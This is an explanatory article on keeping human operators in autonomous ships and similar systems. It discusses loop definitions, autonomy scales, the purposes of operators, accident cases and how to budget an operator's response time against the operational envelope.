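# Keeping people in autonomous ships and other autonomous systems when they cannot act in time

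## What it means to be out of the loop but still in the system

An autonomous ship can carry out some of its key functions, such as steering or keeping a lookout, without human action. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls these ships maritime autonomous surface ships, or MASS. Their designs commonly include an operator, a person on board or ashore who may have to help or take over. Automated cars, aircraft, power stations and weapons have people in comparable positions. In some cases, the person cannot follow events closely enough, or act fast enough, to prevent an accident. Regulators, insurers and designers then have to judge whether the arrangement is defensible.

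An uncrewed container ship, invented for this example, trades along a coast at 12 knots, or about 370 metres a minute. Its software steers, detects other traffic by radar and camera, and changes course to avoid it. An operator in a control room ashore watches this ship and two others. Suppose a fishing boat turns across the bow at close range, the software miscalculates the boat's course, and the operator is busy with another ship. The operator has to notice the problem, work out what the boat is doing and order a turn, and the ship then needs time to turn. If all that takes longer than the two vessels take to meet, the operator cannot prevent the collision, and it is fair to ask why the owner has an operator at all.

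The same operator, however, plans the voyage, answers calls from the port and sends for a tug when the engine fails. The operator may also be the master, the person with legal command of the ship. Anyone with a defined role like this in the wider operation is still in the system, even without moment-by-moment control. A person is out of the loop when they are neither steering the system nor following it moment by moment, and so cannot correct it at once. The operator of the example ship can be out of the loop and still in the system, and may stay that way for hours on a quiet voyage.

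### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the control loop, in which someone observes, decides, acts, observes the result and starts again. In *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) found no consensus on what "out of the loop" meant in research on automated cars. They proposed definitions after a series of meetings between academics, research institutes and industry from Europe, North America and Japan. Their definitions depend on whether the driver is in physical control of the vehicle, and on how much monitoring of the situation the arrangement requires and allows.

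On the example ship, an operator who takes the remote controls and brings the ship alongside a quay is in the loop. If the software does the berthing while the operator follows the approach closely, ready to step in, the operator is on the loop. An operator who turns to another ship's screen is out of the loop for the first ship, even though they are still in the same chair. Operators ashore depend more on the system's setup than car drivers do, because a driver can look through the windscreen, while an operator ashore sees only what the cameras, radar and radio link deliver. A bad enough link can therefore put even an attentive operator out of the loop.

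Where a person is, whether they are watching, and whether they could act in time are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

| Person | Where | Watching this ship? | Able to act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain steering from the bridge | On board | Yes | Usually |
| Captain asleep in the cabin while software steers | On board | No | Only with a very early alarm |
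| Operator following this ship closely in open water | Ashore | Yes | Usually, if the radio link holds |
| Operator busy with another ship | Ashore | No | Only if the alarm leaves time to switch |
| Operator who sees a boat turn across the bow at close range | Ashore | Yes | No |

A captain asleep on board may be further out of the loop than an alert operator many miles away. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, therefore argue that the definition of autonomy should not include location. They say that whether the crew is aboard or ashore affects only the longest time an operator may need before taking control safely. They suggest 20 minutes as an example for a crew asleep on an ocean passage, and think an operator ashore would very likely need less than a minute. Both figures are their own estimates. The shorter one draws on experiments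 with car drivers and assumes a control room where each operator has at most six ships and can pass complicated incidents to colleagues.

In a paper for Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2018), Rødseth had already separated where people are from whether they are available. The scheme has one entry for the ship and one for the shore. Each entry records whether nobody is available, someone is on call but away from the controls, someone is at the controls but not actively using them, or someone is in control. A further mark shows whether the ship or the shore is in charge. The example ship would have nobody on board and a person in charge ashore, who is at the controls and may be attending to other ships. Conventional ships need the same distinctions, because many have engine rooms that are empty for part of the day while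 the officers on the bridge monitor the machinery.

### Control rooms, takeovers and fallback states

A remote operations centre is a control room, away from the ship, where people watch, assist or steer one or more ships. For the example ship, it is the room where the operator has three ships on the screens. The definition in the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers any remote location from which people can operate some or all of a ship's functions, so one ship may have several centres. A second centre could be a backup, or staff in one centre could handle navigation while staff in another look after the engines.

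A takeover is the passage of control from the machine to a person. If fog prevents the example ship's cameras from picking out small boats, the software alerts the operator, who begins to steer from shore. The operator can also start a takeover unprompted, by overriding the software. The transfer itself may need only a switch, but it is harder to first get an operator who monitors several ships into the loop quickly when something unexpected happens. Porathe addresses this problem in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* and suggests running an up-to-date copy of the ship's controlling software in parallel in the control centre, so that the operator keeps a current picture of the situation.

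Researchers use the term situation awareness for knowing what is around the system, what it means and what will happen next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley set out these three levels in 1995, and the IMO defines the term in the same three parts.

- **Perception.** The operator sees a radar echo two nautical miles ahead of the example ship.
- **Comprehension.** The operator recognises the echo as a fishing boat, almost stopped over its nets and unlikely to move out of the way.
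- **Projection.** The operator foresees that the ship will reach the boat in ten minutes if it holds its course and speed.

An operator who has just switched screens may have the first level without the other two. That operator has the controls and can see the echo but has no good basis for choosing a turn to port or starboard.

Some failures, such as a lost radio link, leave nobody able to take over. The machine then needs a fallback state, a condition of acceptable risk that it can reach and hold without human help. If the example ship lost its link, its software might take it to a charted anchorage and drop the anchor. The word "acceptable" is deliberately weaker than "safe". Rødseth and Wennersberg point out that the international vocabulary for autonomous ships requires only that the risk in a fallback state be tolerable, not that it be the lowest available. Rødseth's 2018 paper justifies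 such caution on the grounds that no one can define a completely safe state for a ship against every outside force. The same paper describes last-resort states, such as an anchored ship or one with its propulsion shut down, from which the ship cannot recover without an operator. An operator who could not act during the failure may therefore still have a good deal to do once the ship is at anchor.

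### Numbered scales and what they leave out

Regulators and engineers often compress all of this into a number. In 2018, for a review of its existing rules, the IMO used four degrees of autonomy:

1. The crew on board operate the ship, with some processes automated.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, with a crew on board.
3. People elsewhere control the ship, with no crew on board.
4. The ship's own operating system makes decisions and determines actions.

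The example ship is hard to classify. The lack of crew and the operator's ability to steer it from shore suggest the third degree, but its software makes the decisions for most of the voyage, which suggests the fourth.

The usual scale for cars comes from SAE, an engineering standards body formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers. The current edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) has six levels. The table paraphrases SAE's short descriptors, which SAE warns are not the formal definitions.

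| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drive |
| 1 | Supports steering or speed | Supervise continually and intervene when needed |
| 2 | Supports steering and speed | Supervise continually and intervene when needed |
| 3 | Drives under defined conditions | Drive after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | Drives under defined conditions | Nothing to reduce risk while the system drives |
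| 5 | Drives in all conditions in which humans can drive | Nothing |

At level 3, the driver need not monitor the road while the system is driving, but must take over when the car issues a request. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation*, which covers the 2021 edition, describes a user who may get at least a few seconds to prepare. A level 3 driver can therefore be permitted to be out of the loop and still have to take over at short notice. A level 2 driver who stops watching the road is also out of the loop, but is neglecting the duty to monitor it.

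SAE states that its levels describe the role a person is expected to play, whatever the person actually does. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. The level applies to whichever feature is engaged, so one car can move between levels during a single trip. SAE describes the document as a set of definitions, not a safety standard. The definition of level 3 sets out what the driver has to do without establishing whether drivers can do it.

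Rødseth's 2018 paper notes that schemes for cars commonly assume a person in the vehicle who can act as backup, short trips and no remote control centre. A ship's voyage, by contrast, can last for weeks, and a remote operator can have nothing to do for long stretches before a change that may require a rapid response.

Rødseth and Wennersberg object to numbered scales altogether, mainly because they think autonomy has no degrees. Under given conditions, they argue, people either can trust the automation to control a process without help or they cannot. They accept that ships differ in which functions are autonomous and under what conditions, but say a numeric scale does not easily measure this. They give the example of an ordinary ship's autopilot, which holds a set course. In open water, when the operator knows that the way ahead will be clear for long enough, the autopilot can have charge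 of the ship's safe sailing without supervision, so they call it autonomous. Among obstacles it performs the same function but is merely automatic, because someone has to judge continuously whether it is still safe to leave it on. With an anti-collision radar that alerts the operator early enough, it is autonomous again until the alert sounds.

Besides navigating, a ship has to generate power, stay stable and put out fires, and each of these functions may need a different degree of autonomy. On the example ship, fire protection might have to work unaided for the whole voyage, navigation only in clear weather and light traffic, and berthing not at all, because the operator does it, so no single degree describes the ship. A scale with more levels does not necessarily help either. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a much-cited ten-level scale in 1978. Rødseth and Wennersberg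 read it as leaving the human effectively in control up to level six and the automation in control from level seven, so on their reading only one of the nine steps between levels changes who is in control.

Rødseth and Wennersberg accept that scales serve different purposes, such as comparing systems or sorting existing rules, and concede that a critic could find nothing fundamentally new in their proposal. They replace the levels with a short list of modes, which differ in whether the person or the machine is in control and whether the person must pay continuous attention. The list resembles a small scale, but each mode has stated conditions, which helps anyone judging a particular ship. The IMO takes a similar approach in its 2026 code. Under the code, the description of how a ship operates identifies the autonomous and remotely operated functions, the human or software responsible for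 each, who or what supervises them, and from where. A ship's operational envelope is the broader description of the conditions in which it may operate and the tasks that the machine and people each have in those conditions.

### The order of the judgement

Whether an arrangement like the example ship's is acceptable depends first on the operator's job. An operator needs fast reactions to prevent collisions but not to arrange repairs, and some ships may be better off with no operator. If the operator is there to prevent harm, the next step is to compare the time events would allow with the time a person would need. Tests of people who have been watching for long periods can then show whether the assumed performance is realistic, and therefore how far the case for the ship's safety can depend on it. If it can depend on the operator only a little, the designer needs an arrangement that stays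 safe until help arrives. The law may require a person in charge anyway, in which case someone has to decide who is responsible for an accident that this person could not have stopped.

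## Stating what the person is kept for, and the case for keeping nobody

Each purpose of the example ship's operator needs its own test, and only some of the tests involve speed. An assessor who asks only whether the operator is useful might decide that the whole post is pointless after a collision the operator could not prevent, or that the operator is a safeguard against collisions because they did well in sending for a tug.

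Legal scholars outside shipping also start with what the person is kept for. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, examined how law treats the people involved in automated decisions, from medical diagnosis to weapons. They found that policymakers who want a human involved rarely say what that human should do. They argue that without a stated role, nobody can assess whether the human improves the system or whether the rule requiring one has achieved anything.

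### Seven purposes and their tests

The owner of the example ship might give any of seven reasons for employing an operator or other staff. The table pairs each reason with a test that the owner could fail.

| Purpose | Test of success | Time the person has |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency rescue | The operator prevents harm in a known share of the emergencies that the software cannot handle | Seconds or minutes |
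| Slower recovery | After a failure, the ship gets a repair or a tow before its condition worsens | Hours, sometimes days |
| Setting limits before departure | The ship sails only in conditions that its software can handle | Hours or days |
| Maintenance | Equipment works when the ship needs it, and faults come to light in port | Days or weeks |
| Answering to others | Ports, other ships and investigators get accurate answers while these are still of use | Minutes for a radio call, weeks for an inquiry |
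| Legal command | A named person has the authority and information to give orders that others carry out | Depends on the order |
| Public acceptance | People who share the water accept the ship, knowing what the operator can and cannot do | No deadline at sea |

Setting limits in advance can prevent more collisions than trying to intervene in an emergency. A planner who keeps the example ship in port until fog lifts prevents an emergency that the operator might have had only seconds to handle. The test needs evidence, such as a record of the voyages the planner postponed. If the planner has never postponed one, the limits may be too loose, or the planner may lack the authority to enforce them.

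Maintenance also protects a ship long before anything goes wrong. In March 2019 a blackout left the cruise ship Viking Sky without propulsion or steering in a storm off Norway, and it came within about a ship's length of running aground with 1,374 people on board. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024) attributed the blackout to too little lubricating oil in all the running generators, combined with the ship's motion in rough seas. Topping up oil before a storm does not require quick reactions. But the case only modestly supports keeping a crew on board, because Viking Sky had a crew and the oil was still low. An owner who moves maintenance ashore would have to show that inspections in port catch such faults at least as reliably as a crew does.

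Of the purposes for keeping a person, public acceptance is the easiest to achieve through a misunderstanding. Crootof and colleagues cite research by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. From this, Crootof and colleagues infer that involving a human could make a decision seem more legitimate whether or not the human explains it well. If people along the coast accept the example ship because they imagine someone is steering it, they are mistaken and may stop accepting it after the first accident.

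### Which roles need action in real time

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a human might fill and say that one person often fills several. The list concerns automated decisions in general, but most of it also applies to ships.

Two of the roles cover emergency rescue. In a corrective role, a person corrects the machine when it makes a factual error, applies a sound rule to a situation that the rule does not fit, or shows a bias. In a resilience role, the person acts as a backup when the system breaks down, or shuts it off. Both roles require action before the harm becomes irreversible, and the time available depends on the setting. The US state of Michigan once used software to accuse benefit claimants of fraud. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved, and 44% when a human had reviewed them. Review seems to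 have helped, though many errors remained, and the reviewers did not have to act in the short time before a collision.

A person in a friction role is there to slow the machine down. The example ship might wait outside a port until the operator approves its entry. The operator has to act during the voyage, but a slow answer does no harm as long as the ship can wait safely. A person in an interface role passes information between the system and the people who deal with it. An operator who answers the radio must keep up with the conversation, which may become urgent if another ship calls with a warning.

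The remaining five roles do not require a fast reaction:

- A justificatory role provides reasons for a decision.
- A dignitary role spares people from having a machine alone decide something important about them. It matters little when software steers containers round a headland, and far more when a weapon selects a person.
- An accountability role supplies someone to bear liability or blame.
- A stand-in role demonstrates that somebody has done something about the risks of automation.
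- A "warm body" role preserves a job.

These roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who justifies a decision needs to understand how the machine reached it but doesn't need the power to change it. A person kept only to absorb blame may need no power at all. Crootof and colleagues accept that a human can legitimately be responsible for a decision when they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it. An operator may lack all four, even with a job title and a screen.

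### The case for keeping nobody

Removal can mean taking only the crew off the ship, or removing the operator ashore as well. The owner of the example ship has already taken the crew off. The owner could also have nobody watch the voyage, and keep only staff who maintain the ship in port and arrange help after a breakdown. Some of the arguments for removal support only taking the crew off.

Danger to the crew is the most direct argument for an uncrewed ship. Roberts (2002), using British data from 1976 to 1995, ranked seafaring as the country's second most dangerous occupation after fishing. Much of the danger comes from slips, trips and falls among heavy gear on a moving deck, so a crew member can die on a voyage that leaves the ship undamaged. In NSIA's *Published reports*, 13 of the 30 most recent marine reports listed in July 2026 were classed as "personal injury". Seven of these accidents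 happened on fishing vessels, five on cargo ships and one on a cruise ship. The authority chose which accidents to investigate, so the counts do not give an accident rate. Removing the crew from cargo ships also would not protect fishermen, but injuries like the five on cargo ships could not happen on a ship with nobody on board.

One of the fishing cases shows how a working machine can fail to protect the person using it. NSIA's *Report on marine accident with fall over board from the fishing vessel* (2026) describes a man who fell into the water while setting crab pots alone from the boat Ingun. The boat held its course and speed for almost two hours, until it grounded and sank. Its emergency beacon started a rescue operation only then, and searchers found the man dead.

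This argument does not apply ashore, because an operator in a control room faces none of these dangers. But fatigue affects people both at sea and ashore. In 2022 the freight ferry Commodore Goodwill collided with the fishing boat L'Ecume II off Jersey, and three fishermen died. Davies (2026), in *Tired Condor crew's attention was five times more likely to lapse*, reports that investigators for the Bahamas, where the ferry was registered, blamed shift patterns that left its crew short of sleep and a "normalised" habit of not making proper use of lookouts. Unlike software, an operator on a night shift ashore gets tired, and long, uneventful watching makes it even harder to stay attentive.

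Cost is another reason to question the operator's post. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before leave, sickness and training. Split among the example ship and the two others, that is 1.4 salaries per ship. The money may be well spent if the operator can prevent accidents or handles work that somebody has to do anyway. The owner would do better to spend it on another radar if the operator is there to prevent collisions and cannot.

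For a regulator, the most serious argument for keeping nobody is that an operator can give false assurance. Suppose the example ship's software mishandles one close encounter in 10,000, and the designer assumes that the operator will rescue nine out of ten of these. The designer then expects one encounter in 100,000 to end badly. If the operator can rescue only one in ten, nine in 100,000 will end badly. A regulator who knew that the ship had no effective backup might have insisted on better software, so a nominal operator can leave the ship more dangerous than an openly unsupervised one. This argument holds only where people relax other precautions because of the operator. Where they do not, the only harm from a weak backup is its expense, and it may occasionally help.

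### Human error and the accidents that crews prevent

Supporters of removal often add that human error causes most ship accidents. Dhillon's *Human Reliability and Error in Transportation Systems* (2007) collects studies that found human error behind 62% of 6,091 major accident claims, 84–88% of tanker accidents and 89–96% of collisions. Few accidents would remain if removing people removed their errors and changed nothing else.

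These percentages depend on how far back an investigator looks. The International Union of Marine Insurance attributes about half of the total losses of larger ships between 2012 and 2016 to weather, 20% to grounding, 10% to fire or explosion, 10% to machinery and 5% to collision. The list omits human error because its categories record the immediate event. In August 2015, the cargo ship Daroja and the oil barge Erin Wood converged for almost two hours off Scotland in excellent visibility, then collided. British investigators concluded that neither vessel had kept a proper lookout. One database could reasonably list this accident as a collision and another as human error. Many safety researchers would look further back, because they regard an error as the product of poor design, planning or procedures, which can remain after the crew is removed.

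A bigger difficulty is that accident statistics leave out the accidents that people prevent. In 1991, the tanker Tarnfjord, loaded with 20,000 tonnes of gas oil, was in a narrow Scandinavian channel, about to meet a ferry carrying almost 1,000 people at a bend. The captain ordered the rudder to starboard, but it went to port, turning the tanker into the ferry's path. The captain reversed the engine, realised that this would not stop the turn and radioed the ferry, which immediately swung through a full circle. The ships passed 20 to 30 metres apart. Swedish investigators calculated that if the ferry had acted 30 to 60 seconds later, a collision would have been unavoidable. Because the ships did not collide, the statistics that supporters of removal quote would not include the event.

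Few organisations record such recoveries systematically, but a US Air Force study cited in Nancy Leveson's 1995 book on software safety counted 659 recoveries by aircrew in 681 in-flight emergencies, against 10 pilot errors. Those crews were trained and already in the cockpit, and the captains in the channel were likewise on their bridges and following events. This evidence supports keeping people who are present and following events, but it gives much less support for keeping an operator ashore who is looking at another ship when the rudder jams.

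The unrecorded recoveries can decide whether removal makes ships safer. Take an invented fleet of crewed ships that has 100 accidents over some period, 80 of them involving human error, and suppose that full automation would prevent 60 of the 80. That leaves 40. But suppose the crews had also stopped 500 technical failures from becoming accidents. If the software copes with 90% of those, the other 50 now become accidents. Add 10 accidents of new kinds that the automation itself introduces, and the total is back at 100:

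accidents after removal = present accidents − accidents prevented + recoveries lost + new accidents

100 = 100 − 60 + 50 + 10

If the software handles 98% of the technical failures, only 10 recoveries are lost and the total falls to 60. The outcome depends on how many accidents crews now prevent and how many of those the software could prevent, and the human-error percentages include neither number.

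The new accidents arise partly from how people and machines interact. Control may pass to someone who does not yet understand the situation, or someone may override software that was working adequately. In 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. Crootof and colleagues recount that the captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed. Supporters of removing people can fairly reply that this confusion could not happen on a ship with no helmsmen. But the example ship still has an operator who can take the controls, so errors of this kind remain possible.

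Worldwide losses of ships over 500 gross tons fell from 225 in 1980 to 33 in 2016, even as the merchant fleet grew. Satellite navigation and better autopilots probably contributed. But crews remained on board throughout, so the decline is evidence for automation alongside people.

### Real crews as the standard of comparison

Real crews are not always as alert and well rested as the crews with which critics sometimes compare uncrewed ships. At 5.06 on the morning of 22 May 2025, the 135-metre container ship NCL Salten ran ashore near Trondheim in Norway and stopped a few metres from a house. The Norwegian police stated that none of the 16 people on board was hurt, and that the officer on watch had said in questioning that he fell asleep while alone on duty (Politiet, 2025).

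NSIA had published no report on the grounding by July 2026, so the main official findings come from an inspection and a court judgment. The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025) covers the inspection by the Norwegian Maritime Authority. The ship had missed a course change in the fjord and carried straight on at a reported 16 knots. Its bridge watch alarm, which is meant to rouse an inactive officer and call for help, was off. Inspectors also found that the ship's safety management system did not meet requirements.

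The court gave the captain a suspended sentence of 30 days, according to Levold (2026) in *Kapteinen på «NCL Salten» dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtinga*. He had left the alarm off at departure and taken its key when he went off watch at midnight, so nobody else could switch it on. The court found him inattentive but not deliberately careless, because he had been occupied with other matters, including the ship's draught. The officer on watch denied negligence and was still awaiting trial in August 2026.

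The purposes in the table were split among different people that night. The officer was there to keep the ship out of danger, with the alarm as a backup if he could not. The captain held legal command. In NRK's *Kapteinen erkjenner straffskyld for grunnstøtingen i Trondheim* (2026), his lawyer points out that he had gone off watch five hours before the grounding and was not directly involved, but still had overall responsibility for the ship. Recovery fell to a salvage operation, which refloated the ship five days later. There were 16 people on board, but apparently none of them was in the loop when someone needed to act.

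This is a good case for supporters of removal. Software is good at following a planned route through a fjord, and a ship that made the turn by itself would not have needed the officer to be awake. A spokesperson for the maritime authority said the accident might not have happened if the alarm had been on. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset* reports that the captain's lawyer disputed this in court, arguing that the ship could have grounded anyway because of its speed. Such alarms sound only after a period of inactivity, and a ship at 16 knots covers almost 500 metres a minute. If that period were ten minutes, for instance, the ship would travel nearly five kilometres before the first warning.

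The grounding also partly counts against their case. The alarm was itself automation, and it failed because someone forgot to turn it on and the ship's safety management did not make up for the lapse. The Loadstar's *'No lookouts on either ship' says MAIB report on box ship-tanker collision* mentions that this was the ship's third grounding in three years, which suggests a problem wider than one officer falling asleep. Without a crew, the ship would depend even more on its equipment, which the company would still have to configure and maintain. Aarset (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes Stig Ole Johnsen, a co-editor of the book *Safety by Design*, as saying that removing people is not enough to make autonomous and remotely operated ships safe. Johnsen wants designers to start from the work that operators actually have to do. That is sensible advice for ships that have operators, but it does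 not show that every ship needs one.

One grounding cannot show how often crews fail, but it does show that a crewed bridge can go unwatched. A fair comparison would measure the example ship against ordinary crews on the same route, counting both the crews' lapses and their recoveries.

### When a name for the authorities passes for a rescuer

Suppose the owner of the example ship needs a name to give the authorities, and writes in the permit application that a qualified operator supervises the ship at all times. The software engineers take this to mean that the operator will take over in an emergency, so they program the ship to sound an alarm and hold its heading whenever it cannot find a safe course. The control-room manager takes it to mean that someone must be on duty, and gives that person two more ships and the port paperwork. Each decision is reasonable given how the sentence was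 read, but together they can leave the ship heading towards a fishing boat while the operator is busy with paperwork.

A plainer statement would change the design. If the application stated that the operator commands the ship, answers calls and arranges recovery, but is not expected to prevent sudden collisions, the engineers would have to design the software to slow or turn the ship without the operator's help, and the regulator would test it on that basis. It might then be reasonable for the manager to give the operator the paperwork.

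Sometimes the confusion is deliberate. Crootof and colleagues use the term "faux goals" for cases in which one role hides behind another. Their main example is a profession that defends its jobs by claiming that its members are needed to correct errors. This narrows the choice of remedies, because a regulator worried about errors could also demand better software, though some jobs would be lost. The same thing happens when a person kept to give the authorities a name is presented as someone who can rescue the ship. The regulator believes that the ship has a layer of protection and does not ask for another, and an insurer may price the risk on the same belief. The operator is also exposed to blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which classifies the ways such arrangements fail, finds that the failures are often outside the human's control and warns against making the human a scapegoat.

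Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers state the person's intended role or, if they prefer not to choose one, require designers to state it. A designer who justifies the stated role well could receive lighter oversight, while one who refuses to state the role or misdescribes it could face fines or a presumption of bad faith. Crootof and colleagues suspect that no designer will willingly admit to employing someone to take the blame. A regulator therefore has to compare the statement with the actual arrangement: how many ships the operator watches, whether the operator can override the software, and what the ship does if nobody answers its alarm. If an owner says that the operator is there for emergency rescue but has never worked out how long a rescue would take, the regulator cannot yet assess that claim.

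## Working out whether the person would have time to act

An owner can rely on an operator to prevent an accident only if the available time exceeds the operator's response time by a margin. Available time runs from the request for help to the last moment when action can still prevent harm. Response time is how long the operator takes to notice the request, understand the situation, decide and act.

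available time > response time + margin

Both times vary from one encounter to the next, so a cautious assessor compares a short available time with a long response time. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, build this caution into their definitions. Their response deadline, T_DL, is the minimum time for which the automation can keep a process safe in a given situation. Their maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. Safe operation then requires

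T_DL > T_MR

Designers need a further margin to cover errors in both values, because these are estimates rather than true limits. The IMO code of 2026 recommends giving operators "ample time" to establish situation awareness and take control, but it gives no figure, so each owner has to propose one and defend it.

### What takes up the response time

When the example ship asks for help, six things have to happen before it is out of danger:

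1. The request, with radar and camera data, travels from the ship to the control room.
2. The operator notices the alarm and leaves whatever they were doing for another ship.
3. The operator gains situation awareness.
4. The operator decides what to do.
5. The operator enters an order, which travels back to the ship.
6. The ship turns or slows down, which takes a heavy vessel some time after the order arrives.

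An assessor can count the sixth step as part of the response time or take it off the available time, but should not do both. Taking it off the available time is usually easier, because the result is the distance at which the turn must begin.

While the link works, its delay is short. For *FjordLink*, Denizer, Dohse and Landsiedel (2025) measured delays for four months from a research vessel on the Kiel Fjord in Germany. The vessel travelled at up to 20 km/h, a little slower than the example ship. While it was moving, the median round trip took 46 milliseconds over Starlink's satellite network, and 38 and 41 milliseconds over two 5G networks. On the worse of the 5G networks, one round trip in a hundred took about 1.4 seconds or longer. The example ship would travel less than nine metres in 1.4 seconds. *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (2026) reports a similarly short delay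 of about 20 milliseconds between each of two cruise ships and the ground network.

Software adds to the delay by packing each message at one end and unpacking it at the other. In *Advancing Remote Control Capabilities for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Bokern, Piotrowski and Steidel (2025) included this time when they measured the delay of control messages to a test vessel in a harbour. The average delay was 0.28 seconds over 5G and 0.63 seconds over LTE (4G). Both are below the one-second limit they cite from the guidelines of Bureau Veritas, which certifies ships.

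A poor link may also slow the operator by degrading the video. In the same trials, 15% to 24% of the video packets were lost over LTE, compared with 3% to 5% over 5G, and the signal weakened near cranes and dry docks. An operator trying to tell a fishing boat from a buoy could easily lose more time to a picture that keeps breaking up than to the delay itself.

### How the operational envelope sets deadlines

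To calculate available time in advance, a designer needs a record of who does what in every condition the ship may meet, which the operational envelope provides. Rødseth and colleagues proposed it because most guidelines for approving autonomous ships tied approval to a geographic area, so moving a ship to a new route could mean a costly new approval. The car industry already had a way of describing the conditions in which its automation works, but it leaves out what people have to do.

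The method starts with states. A state, written **c**, records outside conditions such as wind and traffic together with the condition of the ship's own equipment. All the states in which the ship may operate form the set O. To find them, the designer breaks voyages into phases and groups similar phases into use cases, each with its own set of states U_i. In the paper's example, a ship sails between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway. A return trip has 20 legs and port operations, which reduce to six use cases. The envelope is the union of their states:

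O = ⋃_i U_i

The designer then takes each function, such as navigation or power generation, and divides the envelope into parts. M_jk is part k for function j, and it assigns the function to software, to people or to both. On the example ship, one part for navigation might cover open water in good visibility, with the software in charge, and another might cover berthing, with the operator in charge. The parts have to meet three conditions:

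- M_j = ⋃_k M_jk ≅ O. Together, the parts for a function cover the whole envelope.
- ⋂_k M_jk = ∅. The parts do not overlap. Read literally, the formula excludes only a state that lies in every part at once, but the accompanying text requires all the parts to be separate from each other.
- For every state **c** in O and every function j, there is some k for which **c** ∈ M_jk. This follows from full coverage, and it means that every function always has an assigned controller, unless the designer has marked it inactive.

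If two parts overlapped, the operator and the software could both be in charge of steering and give conflicting orders, and if there were a gap between the parts, neither would be in charge.

Each function has its own deadline in a given state, and the shortest one governs the whole ship:

T_DL = min_j FDL(M_j, **c**)

FDL stands for the calculation of each function's deadline. If the example ship's navigation software could manage for nine minutes, but a failing cooling pump would stop the engine in four, the operator would have four minutes to act.

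Comparing the deadline with the operator's response time shows whether the operator may leave the controls. Rødseth and colleagues distinguish four cases.

| Case | Deadline | May the operator leave the controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator exclusive | T_DL = 0 | No |
| Operator assisted | Above zero, but the software cannot calculate it | For short periods, on their own judgement |
| Autonomous control | T_DL > T_MR | Yes, until the software calls |
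| Full autonomy | No limit | Yes, and nobody has to be on call |

Under autonomous control, the example ship's operator can attend to another ship because the software will alert them early enough to return. The software keeps controlling the ship while it waits for a response. If the operator doesn't respond by the deadline, it takes the ship to a fallback state, such as stopping and holding position. In the operator-assisted case, the software might be able to control the ship without help for just as long, but nobody knows how long that is.

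In *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (2020), Fjørtoft and Rødseth explain how to work out the operator's deadline by tracing how a situation could get worse. In their example, a ship follows a planned track while its software monitors visibility and how close other vessels will pass. A predicted passing distance of less than one nautical mile starts collision avoidance, and if nothing else works, the ship makes a full stop. The designer traces each path from normal sailing to a fallback and adds up the minimum time the ship would spend in each state. The shortest total is the deadline, so if one path takes at least nine minutes and another at least four, the operator has four minutes to act.

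This calculation fails when nobody can say beforehand whether the software will handle a situation or need the operator, because there is then no definite time to add up. Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest that the designer either limit how long the software may try before it calls for help or put the operator in charge of those situations from the start. With a one-minute limit, the example ship's software would have to raise the alarm if it had not found a way round a cluster of fishing boats in that time, even if its latest attempt looked promising. Either remedy also makes the software easier to test, because it settles which cases the software has to handle.

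An envelope can also allow for things going wrong. *Ships and marine technology* (2022), a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), includes "tolerable events" in the envelope. These are events, such as reduced communications and operator errors, for which the design has a response that keeps the ship within the envelope. A late answer from the operator can therefore be part of normal planning, provided the designer has worked out what the ship does next.

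The weak point of this method is that the list of states may be incomplete, which could make the calculated deadline too long. Rødseth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are still working on how to make sure an envelope is complete.

### How long captains say they need

Defining the envelope also requires a value for the response time, and the published values are rough. Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggested less than two minutes for a remote operator called away from other tasks, and less than ten for someone who might be asleep. A year later, Rødseth and colleagues put these figures at about one minute and 20 minutes. Rødseth and Wennersberg estimated less than a minute for an operator ashore. They based this on car experiments in which seven seconds seemed to be enough, but they accept that understanding a ship's situation is a different process.

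Captains have long experience of a similar task. While a captain rests in the cabin, a junior officer runs the ship. When the officer calls, the captain has to find out what is wrong and may have to take over. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 47 master mariners, who are qualified to command a merchant ship, about how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The average answer was 2.9 minutes for emergencies and 6.1 minutes for routine calls. For an emergency, nine captains answered five minutes, and the longest answer was ten.

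The survey also asked captains about particular calls. In their most recent emergency, they said they had taken 3.2 minutes on average and had 10.3 minutes available. In their most stressful one, they had taken 3.1 minutes and had 8.1 available, so they were hardly any faster when they had less time. Wróbel and colleagues think captains hurry to every call and learn how urgent it is only when they arrive. Experience did not seem to help either, since its correlation with the reported times was almost exactly zero. An owner should therefore be wary of assuming that an urgent alarm or an experienced operator will shorten the response.

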